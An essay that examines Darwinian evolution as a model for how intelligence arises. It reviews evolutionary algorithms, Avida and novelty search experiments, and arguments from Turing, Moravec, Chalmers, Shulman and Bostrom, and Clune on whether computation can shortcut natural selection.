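# Darwinian evolution as a model for how intelligence arises, and whether computation can shortcut it

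## How natural selection searches, and what a shortcut would be

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea jointly in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. In under four billion years, the process has produced bacteria, insects, octopuses and people, and it is the only process known to have produced intelligence without a designer. Researchers in artificial intelligence have therefore long treated it as a model, or at least as proof that intelligence can arise this way. They disagree about what else it proves. A computer can copy, vary and select much faster than living populations can, and it can also run kinds of search that they don't. Whether any of this amounts to a shortcut past those billions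 of years depends on how natural selection searches.

### Copying, variation and reproduction

In the 1970s, the geneticist Richard Lewontin summarized Darwin's argument as three conditions: individuals in a population differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble everybody else, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's own examples, about wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, which also have long legs.

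The simplest mathematical version, the replicator dynamics, takes a large population of two types, A and B, that copy themselves exactly. If A makes up a fraction *p* of the population, and the two types leave *a* and *b* offspring on average, then A's share in the next generation is

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The ratio of A to B is therefore multiplied by *a*/*b* every generation, like money earning compound interest. A type that starts at 1 percent of the population and leaves 10 percent more offspring than its rival reaches 99 percent in about 97 generations. With a 1 percent advantage, it takes about 924 generations, which is still a short time for most species.

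Biologists call an organism's expected number of offspring its fitness, so an animal with an even chance of leaving none or ten has a fitness of five. Differences in fitness do not guarantee that a population will change, because offspring may not resemble their parents closely enough to preserve the gains. In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a case in which tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but the offspring of tall individuals are slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel and leave the population as it was.

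All of this concerns how a trait spreads once it exists. Hugo de Vries, the botanist who gave the word "mutation" its modern sense, thought selection could do no more than that. He called it a sieve, which creates nothing. Godfrey-Smith argues convincingly that although selection doesn't cause mutations, it can make a new trait more likely to appear by multiplying the organisms that are one mutation away from having it. Suppose an eye depends on many genes, and some organisms carry a set of genes, X, that lacks only one of the necessary mutations. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that this mutation occurs once in a million births. If only ten organisms with X are born in each generation, the eye will take about 100,000 generations to appear on average. But if X is useful for some other reason, selection multiplies its carriers, and once a million of them are born in each generation,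 the expected wait is about one generation.

Natural selection involves no foresight. An early step towards the eye, perhaps a patch of light-sensitive cells, spread because of what it did at the time, and it looks like a step towards an eye only in hindsight. Mutation alone would almost never produce an eye, because its changes are indiscriminate, and selection alone can only keep what already exists. The two have to alternate many times. Empedocles and Lucretius both imagined an early age of haphazard creatures followed by a culling of the monsters. This comes close to Darwin's idea, but in their accounts the sorting happened once and nothing built on the survivors. The argument for repeated mutation and selection applies only to traits that need many changes, as eyes and brains do. If one mutation could produce a trait in any organism, selection would not make its first appearance any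 likelier.

### The weasel

The zoologist Richard Dawkins quantified the power of this repetition in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. With 26 letters and a space available for each position, there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. A computer that had typed ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than one in a thousand trillion of them.

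Dawkins's program also began with a random string. It made many copies with an occasional typing error, kept whichever copy most resembled the target, and copied that one. In one run he printed, the string read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL after 30 generations and matched the target after 43.

The huge difference comes from partial credit. Random typing gives none, so a string with 27 of its 28 characters correct counts for no more than gibberish. Dawkins's program keeps most of the correct characters while copying errors supply the next one, which splits one practically impossible problem into 28 easy ones. Someone who could test each position separately would need at most 28 × 27, or 756, attempts.

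Dawkins warned his readers that the weasel program is misleading as a model of evolution. The program compares every string with a phrase that the programmer chose in advance, so in a sense it already contains its answer. Evolution has no such phrase or distant goal, and selection depends on whether an organism reproduces now.

The weasel example also makes the search look smoother than it may be. Biologists often picture a fitness landscape, in which every possible genome is a point, similar genomes lie next to each other, and height stands for fitness. The weasel's landscape is a single even slope up to the target, because each correct letter adds to the score regardless of the others. A real population can end up on a low hill where every small change lowers fitness. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) contrast a landscape with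 smooth paths from simple nervous systems to human brains with one in which workable designs are rare and isolated. They count the shape of the landscape for intelligence among the unknown facts on which the difficulty of the whole problem depends.

Dawkins later preferred programs, written by other people, that bred simulated spider webs and scored each web by the flies it caught. The programmers had to choose that measure of success, but they didn't have to design the winning web beforehand. Artificial evolution means copying, varying and selecting programs, networks or simulated creatures inside a computer. The experimenter usually sets the score that counts as "fitness", whereas in biology no one sets it.

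### How three methods pick their next candidate

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Building one means searching for parameter values that work. Three search methods come up often in arguments about evolution, and they differ in how they choose which values to try next.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them all and breeds from the better ones. In the traditional form that *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. The algorithm then combines the parents' parameters, a step called crossover, and adds random mutations. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a much simpler version without crossover. From a population of about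 a thousand networks, the algorithm kept the highest scorers, drew parents from that group at random, and added a little noise to every parameter of each copy. It also carried the best network over unchanged. This method evolved networks of more than four million parameters that played Atari games roughly as well as the leading methods of the day. Many people had assumed this was impossible for networks of that size.

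An evolution strategy can keep a single network instead of a lasting population, as the one in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) does. Each round, the method makes many copies of the network, shifts each copy's parameters by a random amount and scores the results. It then moves the original network's parameters in the direction of the average shift, weighted by score, and discards the copies, so no copy has descendants. Because this weighted average approximates the slope of the landscape at that point, Such and colleagues class the method with gradient methods despite its name.

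Gradient descent calculates how to improve a network instead of testing random copies of it. It measures the error in the network's output, uses calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, changes all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats. People in the field nearly always mean this process when they speak of training a network. One calculation yields a separate correction for every parameter, and there may be billions of them. But the method needs a mathematical function that connects the parameters to the error and has derivatives it can calculate, and natural selection has no such function to use between a wolf's genes and the number of pups it leaves.

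In ordinary use, all three methods adjust a list of parameters whose layout somebody has already fixed, just as the weasel phrase always has 28 characters. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, considers this a serious difference from biology and argues that genetic algorithms are good at tuning a structure a designer has specified but poor at coming up with new structures.

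### What evolution was selecting for

A search for intelligence needs a definition of what would count as finding it. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected and examined more than 70 definitions. Most of those from psychologists involved an individual, surroundings it does not fully know, and some kind of success. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed these features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This implies learning, because a wide range of environments will contain situations that nothing could have prepared the agent for. A working definition of intelligence is therefore the capacity to learn and to solve problems across many different environments. This definition doesn't mention neurons, silicon or consciousness, so it is useful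 for asking whether very different processes can produce intelligence.

Speed belongs in the definition too. Legg and Hutter remark that trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a hard problem without requiring much intelligence. Natural selection works roughly this way, so on this account it is not very intelligent itself, even though some of its results are.

Natural selection favors reproduction, not intelligence. Legg and Hutter joke that if the number of offspring were the measure of intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. There are some 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes, the group of simple cells that includes bacteria, and fewer than 10¹⁰ people. Intelligence spreads only where it leads to more descendants, and often it does not. Shulman and Bostrom note that smarter animals may need more energy and take longer to mature, and that in a deadly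 environment few individuals live long enough to benefit much from learning. For most of the few billion years that evolution took, and in most lineages, selection favored other traits, so we can't infer from those years how long a search for intelligence has to take.

### Three shortcuts that debates run together

This leaves room for a shortcut, but people who argue about whether one exists often have different things in mind.

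The most literal proposal is to run the same process faster. Shulman and Bostrom call the reasoning behind it the argument from evolutionary algorithms. According to this argument, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through, and so they should produce comparable results. Whether this works depends on how much computation it requires and how much of the world must be simulated. Natural evolution took place in a real physical environment. A sceptic may insist that simulated creatures need a physically realistic one too, and if that meant accuracy down to the last molecule, the computation would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence, but this is a judgement about plausibility, and they have no experiment to settle it.

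Another proposal is to keep variation and selection but engineer the search better. An engineer whose computers run on mains electricity does not have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. She can also leave out the arms race between parasites and immune systems, stop producing mutations that have always proved lethal, and replace the challenges of the savannah with a graded series of tests. Raw computing speed matters less here, since the hope is to skip most of the work. But unlike nature, she has to write a score that rewards intelligence itself and cannot be satisfied by a trick that happens to pass the tests.

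Another option is to start from what evolution has already made. A large language model learns by gradient descent to predict text written by people, whose brains evolved and whose ancestors developed their languages over millennia. Erden points out that such models depend on a vast body of human language that people all over the world put on the internet over decades. This search therefore doesn't need to repeat the evolution that came before the text. It depends on how much of human intelligence the text preserves, not on how many organisms lived and died during that evolution.

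Evidence about one of these shortcuts may well be irrelevant to another. For example, an impressive language model does not show that anyone could rerun evolution with a reasonable amount of computation, and a simulated ecosystem that stops producing anything new after a week is not evidence against learning from text.

The main positions in the debate treat these shortcuts differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if unguided selection could produce intelligence, human engineers probably can too, by whatever method suits them. Others propose evolving intelligence again inside computers, because selection is the only method known to have worked from scratch. A third group holds that training on human data makes this unnecessary, because the data already contain much of what evolution and culture produced. Others reject all three positions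 and argue that intelligence depends on a living, physical process that no computation can replace, however fast or well designed.

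## The view that engineers can do what unguided selection did

Alan Turing compared engineers with natural selection in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation (Turing, 1950). He also asked how anyone would write a program that could play it. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away.

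To save time, Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure which variant is better. An experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could also probably think of a change to fix it, rather than wait for a lucky mutation.

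Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines, but about 25 years later Moravec thought he had found one.

### Flight as a precedent

Moravec (1976) argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that designing something as good as what we find in nature can't be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and after the first successes engineers needed only a few decades to surpass these animals. He expected artificial intelligence to follow the same course.

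He put evolution and engineering on the same footing because both have to search, and both shorten the search by building in stages. If a device has 20 parts with ten options for each, testing every combination would take 10²⁰ trials. Testing five subassemblies of four parts each would take only 5 × 10⁴, or 50,000, plus whatever it takes to fit the five together. Evolution went from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs, and engineers also build with components that already work.

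Moravec stated his principle in two ways: we can design whatever nature has produced, and we shouldn't expect to find anything in nature that is too difficult for our technology to build. These are logically the same claim, so neither supports the other. Taken literally, the claim was false in 1976, when no laboratory could build a living bacterium from raw chemicals. It is more plausible as a claim about what engineers can do eventually, but that version doesn't specify when.

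Moravec used computing power to estimate when machines might match humans. He compared the problem to early aircraft, which failed because they lacked a light, strong engine. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. He estimated that the computers of his day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought the gap could close in ten years and that human equivalence would follow, perhaps by the next decade.

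*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned set of notes on a related paper of Moravec's, is in a Stanford directory labelled with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The commentator doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suspected that existing computers might manage it if programmed well enough. The doubts were justified on timing. By 2010 the fastest computers were far more than a million times faster than Moravec's, yet Chalmers could still write that software was the main bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. But Moravec was right that power matters. The large neural networks that came later would have been unworkable on the machines of 1976, and even his critic allowed that the shortest path might include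 the millionfold increase in processing power.

The history of flight gives this view some support. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes an imaginary sceptic who objects that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, so inventors might also have to breed flying machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. They didn't have to, and the essay's data support the rival forecaster, who expected flight to arrive at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. But people choose flight as the precedent knowing that it worked out, so we can't use it to estimate how often such forecasts succeed.

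### Chalmers's two premises

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution did so, we can produce artificial intelligence of at least that level before long. He took "before long" to mean within centuries, and he set aside catastrophes and deliberate decisions not to build it. He supported the second premise with an argument close to Turing's remark, that evolution had neither intelligence nor forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be much faster.

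He also listed possible objections. Evolution may have had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, needed a history too complex to repeat, or been enormously lucky. To deal with these, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the conditional premise easier to accept but the factual one harder to establish, because someone who suspects extraordinary luck can now deny that evolution produced intelligence in the required way.

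In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers responded to Arkady Plotnitsky's concern that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. He argued that nobody needs to emulate the whole history of life. A process that resembles it in the relevant respects and produces intelligence would be enough, even if it took a quite different route. That seems right, but it leaves open which respects are relevant. He ultimately gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, behind the argument that engineers could copy a human brain in software, because of the worries about complexity and luck.

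### What each reconstruction needs

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that Chalmers's second premise could rest on two different kinds of reasoning, and they wrote out both. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
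4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long.

The argument has three premises. Evolution produced human intelligence; if it did, doing so wasn't hard; and if it wasn't hard for evolution, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. "Not hard" here means that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the third. The second is suspect, because any intelligent species will find that it evolved, however unlikely that was.

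The evolutionary argument depends on the premise that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. One reason to believe this might be optimism that AI researchers will keep finding clever new methods. But the argument provides no evidence for that optimism, and it was meant to persuade people who lack it. Someone with enough optimism would not need the argument, because they could expect researchers to solve even problems that had been extremely hard for blind selection. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the argument can easily become circular.

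Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, still treats evolution's success as an upper bound on difficulty. If evolution needs an amount of search *E* to solve a problem, and intelligent search is *s* times as efficient, engineers need *E*/*s*. The history of life is evidence about *E*, but *s* must be estimated from other evidence, and Shulman notes that it may vary from problem to problem. It is huge for fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people mastered easily by evolution's standards. It seems to have been much smaller for seeing, hearing and common sense, which humans do most naturally and which Moravec, in 1976, found hardest to automate.

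A defence that avoids circularity would compare evolution and engineers on problems both have solved. AI Impacts (2020) made such a comparison for flight, to learn what to expect from AI. It used two measures of performance and named others it might have used, such as turning, hovering and landing, so even here the value of *s* depends on what one chooses to measure. Progress in AI is more direct evidence, but anyone who cites it is arguing from what engineers have already built, so the comparison with evolution adds little.

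The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and replaces the other two with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun our ancestors' selection. This version depends on how much computing power that would take, rather than on a general faith in engineers' ingenuity. Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated that straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing power. A defender must therefore show that a better search could avoid most of that computation, or fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

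### Where natural selection wastes effort

Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could produce intelligence much more efficiently than natural selection did. Most selection acts on other traits, and the drawbacks of a better brain can cancel most of its benefit. If these drawbacks cut a 10 percent reproductive advantage to 1 percent, the trait takes nearly ten times as many generations to spread. The delays add up because an improvement that builds on the trait can appear in only a few animals until the trait has spread.

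Evolution keeps no record of what has failed, so populations go on producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers. Turing had already remarked that nature could hardly keep track of the genetic combinations it has tried. A program can store its failures and avoid them, and it can also exploit statistical similarities between mutations. If forty different changes that strengthen one type of connection have all helped, an engineer will try strengthening the remaining connections of that type together, whereas under natural selection each mutation has to arise and be tested in living animals. The evolution strategies described earlier do something similar when they pool the scores of many random changes into one estimate of which way to move.

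Selection also gets stuck on the low hills of the fitness landscape. Moravec's anonymous critic wrote in 1976 that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". The vertebrate eye may be an example. Moravec mentions that the octopus's optic nerve connects to the back of its retina, so the octopus has no blind spot. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it. Rerouting them would presumably take many changes that made sight worse before they made it better. An engineer who noticed the fault could redraw the eye, or let the search accept worse candidates for a while.

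To benefit from any of this, an engineer has to know which parts of evolution's work she can skip. Shulman and Bostrom mention a disagreement about this. Legg has argued that people could repeat evolution's relevant progress much faster because nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so engineers could ignore most of the history of life. Eric Baum, in *What is Thought?* (2004), held that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, because the organization of the genome had itself become a valuable representation for evolution to work with. If Baum is right, some of the apparent waste made later search more efficient, and an engineer who skips it will need a substitute. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the total savings, and they doubted that the savings would be large enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work.

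### Whether intelligence can leave biology

Even an efficient search would fail if intelligence depended on living material. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reason to think that at least the process of selection does not. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he described natural selection as an algorithm, and a review in The New York Review of Books explains the three properties he had in mind. An algorithm is substrate-neutral, which means that it works because of its logic, whatever the material, as long division gives the same answer in pencil or chalk. Each step is mindless and simple enough for a cogwheel to carry out. The results are guaranteed, meaning that whatever the algorithm does, it does every time.

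This supports the engineers less than it may seem to. An algorithm can include random steps, so the guarantee doesn't make intelligence a likely outcome of selection. Opening a tin also has all three properties, since various tools will do, no step requires thought, and the tin ends up open, but simulating a tin-opener doesn't open a real tin. The engineers can reply that they want information from the search, such as a list of network parameters, which works just as well once it is copied out of the simulation. Chalmers makes that reply easier by measuring intelligence entirely by a system's behaviour. People who think the physical process contributes something no program can capture will not accept that a search inside a computer could find the right information.

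A preprint from September 2026 offers a more specific account of what engineers should take from biology. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, asks what any system, living or artificial, must compute in order to survive in a changing environment. He proposes six operations:

- Arouse: match the level of activity to the situation.
- Orient: select the inputs that matter.
- Valence: judge whether something is good or bad for the system.
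- Position: locate oneself and other things in space.
- Boundary: tell oneself apart from the surroundings.
- Attune: adjust in response to experience.

Page listed an operation only if it was necessary for survival, appeared in lineages that evolved independently, relied on machinery that evolution has conserved, and was not a combination of the others. He rejected escape from danger because it combines judging the threat, locating it, attending to a way out and mobilizing energy. He concludes that machine intelligence should use the functions that evolution arrived at but does not need the brain's neural design.

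Page calls this a working hypothesis and leaves open whether the six operations are a complete set. He defined them from the start as independent of their material, so that independence is not a discovery. The operations are also a long way from intelligence. He drew up his initial candidates by asking whether an amoeba could do them, and he cites amoebae as organisms that perform the operations he settled on. So the list can't explain the difference between an amoeba and a person, which engineers who want human-level intelligence have to build.

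### How soon "before long" is

Chalmers used the evolutionary argument to support a larger one, in which machines that match human intelligence design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the explosion but grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He criticizes the growth that is supposed to follow, so most of his criticism doesn't address the inference that engineers can produce intelligence because unguided selection did.

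Thorstad's evidence that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones does bear on how quickly engineers can be expected to succeed. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. In the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money, as the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. This weakens the case for anyone who believes engineers can do what unguided selection did because they expect human problem-solving to keep improving. It doesn't weaken it much if human-level AI is close to what researchers already know how to do, since Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. We can't infer how close human-level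 AI is from the fact that evolution produced brains.

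## The view that intelligence should be evolved inside computers

Moravec and Chalmers left engineers free to build intelligence by any method. A smaller group of researchers wants to use selection itself, because it doesn't require knowing beforehand how a mind works. People have been trying this for almost as long as there have been electronic computers.

### From number organisms to virtual creatures

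In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, began simulating evolution on the institute's computer. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko et al., 2026) calls these the first known experiments on artificial organisms and simulated evolution. The machine had about five kilobytes of memory, which gave him a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. In every generation, each number copied itself to a distance equal to its value, so a 3 copied itself three cells to the right and a −3 three cells to the left. If a copy landed in an occupied cell, the number already there triggered a further copy at a distance equal to its own value. When different numbers landed in the same cell, a collision rule either cleared the cell or wrote a new number into it as a mutation.

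Rows of random numbers produced groups that reproduced as units. Barricelli reported that some groups repaired damage and others were parasites that could copy themselves only next to a host. Ashford and colleagues caution that he lacked the resources to verify these claims rigorously.

Barricelli's early organisms had no task beyond persisting, but later researchers gave theirs one. In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel evolved finite-state machines, devices that have a fixed set of internal states and switch between them as each symbol arrives. He scored each machine on how well it predicted the next symbol in a sequence, then randomly altered the better ones. John Holland developed the genetic algorithm and set out its theory in a 1975 book. He gave crossover a central role because it might combine small useful pieces from two parents into a larger one.

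In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together. The creatures were made of jointed blocks and lived in a simulated physical world. He selected them for swimming, walking or following a light, or made two of them compete for a cube. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, count Sims's work among the impressive successes of coevolution, in which a candidate's score depends on its rivals. They add that such contests often settle at a mediocre level or cycle through the same strategies.

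Sims's creatures are good evidence that selection can produce designs nobody thought of, but weaker evidence that it can produce something like a mind, which presumably needs many parts that are useless until they work together.

### Stepping stones to a complex function

Darwin worried about the eye for this reason, and he answered that complicated organs evolve from simpler ones that were useful for something else. The biologist Richard Lenski, with Ofria and colleagues, tested that answer in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, a platform in which short programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processing time, and in which they could record every ancestor. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that were 50 instructions long and could only replicate.

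A program could earn extra processing time by reading in strings of 32 bits and writing out the correct result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, did any logic. At each position it returned 0 if both inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise. A program had to build every other function out of nands and instructions for moving data around. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which returns 1 wherever two strings agree. It needs at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers managed to write for it took 19 instructions. The rewards grew with difficulty, from doubling a program's energy supply for the simplest functions to multiplying it by 32 for EQU.

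The researchers then varied which functions paid.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million where everything was rewarded. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, and without the smaller rewards, selection had no intermediate steps to preserve on the way to EQU.

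The middle row shows where the experiment goes furthest beyond Dawkins's weasel, because no single route to EQU was compulsory in Avida. Leaving out any one or two of the simpler rewards lowered the success rate from 46 percent to 34 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Each of the eight simpler functions was also missing from the immediate parent of at least one EQU program.

Lenski and colleagues followed one successful lineage step by step. EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, in a program of 60 instructions. Deleting any one of 35 of those instructions eliminated EQU, and 22 of the 35 also contributed to simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU was harmful. It removed the program's ability to perform NAND, the function that a single nand computes, and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU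 program, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it. So a population can sometimes leave a low hill in a fitness landscape by going down first, provided that the way up is only one mutation away.

The researchers expected some readers to accuse them of stacking the deck by choosing a complex function that could evolve from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. The reply is a sound defence of Darwin, but it raises a problem for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence, because the simpler rewards have to come from somewhere. Logic functions are easy to arrange from simple to complex because they are all combinations of one operation, and nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the eight simpler rewards can be removed with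 the complex function still evolving, because it tested removing only one or two of them, or all of them.

### How a goal can mislead the search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that supplying the missing rewards by scoring progress toward the goal often backfires when the goal is difficult. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You have to push them together first to get free, so a search that rewarded outward movement would discard the only move that works. They call such a score deceptive. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious the objective, the less well the score guides the search.

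Their alternative, novelty search, keeps the machinery of artificial evolution and replaces the score.

1. The experimenter decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the place where it stops.
2. The program runs every candidate and records what it did.
3. Each candidate's score is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours, among both the current population and an archive of earlier ones. For a candidate *x* whose nearest neighbours are μ₁ to μₖ, the score is ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)].
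4. Candidates that score above a threshold go into the archive, so the same behaviour will earn less next time.
5. The highest scorers reproduce with variation, and the cycle starts again. The program checks whether anyone has reached the goal only in order to know when to stop.

A simulated two-legged robot illustrates why novelty search might produce useful behaviour. At first the robot falls over, and novelty search rewards it for falling in a new way. Once it has used up the easy ways to fall, it has to stay up for a while to do something new. Scoring by distance would instead favour whichever robot fell the farthest forward, which may never lead to walking.

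In the main test, a neural network had a fixed amount of time to steer a robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that worked as a compass toward the goal. Lehman and Stanley drew two mazes in which blind alleys ended close to the goal, so a robot scored on its final distance from the goal could do well by driving into one and staying there. In the harder maze, the search had to go through robots with considerably worse scores before it could find one that got through the maze. Both searches evolved their networks with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the difference between the searches was how they chose which robots reproduced.

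Novelty search produced robots that reached the goal after significantly fewer trials than the search that rewarded robots for getting close to it. The advantage persisted when the experimenters used more detailed descriptions of behaviour. In a separate experiment with two-legged robots, novelty search also evolved walkers that went significantly farther than those evolved with an explicit objective.

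Many different networks will steer a robot into the same corner, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks, and a search that tries not to repeat behaviours can cover a closed maze, including the goal, fairly quickly. By describing behaviour as a final position, the experimenters had chosen which differences the search would count. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure has to fit the problem and that the method is no panacea. Their experiments are convincing evidence that closeness to a goal can be a bad guide, but they don't show that a search for novelty would find intelligence in a world where most new behaviour is useless.

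### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune built these ideas into a plan for the whole of AI. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) begins by criticising how researchers invent components, such as memory systems, attention mechanisms and ways to explore, on the assumption that someone will later put them all together. He lists dozens of candidate components and asks how many more are missing. Even with a complete list, he argues, combining them would be a huge job, because a version of one component that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and the engineers would be debugging a machine made of black boxes. He thinks this might take something like the Apollo programme.

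Clune proposes an AI-generating algorithm that learns as much of the design as possible. It rests on what he calls three pillars.

The first pillar is to search automatically for a network's architecture, the way its parts are arranged and connected. The second is to learn the learning algorithm. An outer loop, which corresponds to evolution, adjusts the learner between lifetimes, and an inner loop is the learning that happens within a lifetime. In some of the systems Clune describes, the outer loop sets a network's connections, which then stay fixed while the network learns new tasks only through changes in its internal activity. The third pillar is to generate the environments and tasks that learners practise on, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied of the three.

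Clune expected learned design to win mainly because of the history of the field. Early researchers tried to program computer vision by hand, and it worked badly. Next they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power for an algorithm to learn the entire system, which worked better and on many more tasks. Clune saw learned methods replace hand-designed ones in speech and translation too. By 2019 automated searches had found network architectures that beat the best human designs on two standard image-recognition benchmarks. He also expected his approach to benefit more from growing computing power, since it can use any amount.

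These precedents are good evidence that learning beats hand-coding when there is enough data, but they aren't specifically evidence for artificial evolution. The vision systems of 2012 learned by gradient descent from images people had labelled, and Clune notes that the outer loop doesn't have to be evolutionary either. He thought it more likely than not, though with high uncertainty, that an AI-generating algorithm would reach general AI first, and he expected hand-built systems to be more useful in the near to middle term. The second expectation has held up well, since the large language models that followed use an architecture people designed.

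Clune's other reason, shared by everybody in this camp, is that evolution has already worked once. This supports his third pillar more directly than the other two. He takes an example from Stanley and Lehman. If you tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero and selection would have nothing to act on. Natural evolution instead kept producing new niches. Gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs, cheetahs created one for the microbes inside them, and one of the niches that accumulated this way favored human intelligence. Clune wants programs that keep generating new challenges in this way, along with agents that can meet them.

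Clune didn't think novelty alone was enough, because on Earth there is also competition within each niche, where faster cheetahs replace slower ones. He and his colleagues therefore developed quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate of each kind. A search for walking robots might keep the fastest tall one and the fastest short one, even if the short one is much slower. If a mutated copy of the tall robot is short and faster than the current short champion, it replaces that champion. Clune found that such transfers often restart progress in a line that has stopped improving, much as radar engineering changed kitchens by producing the microwave oven. But he couldn't say what the program that generates the challenges should be rewarded for.

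### Programs that start copying themselves

Some researchers would set no reward. In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) argues that this would leave programs without a score to game. He proposes a world in which programs compete for a limited supply of computational energy and dissolve when they can't maintain themselves. The proposal is theoretical, and Zare concedes that the equation governing energy is still a designed selection criterion.

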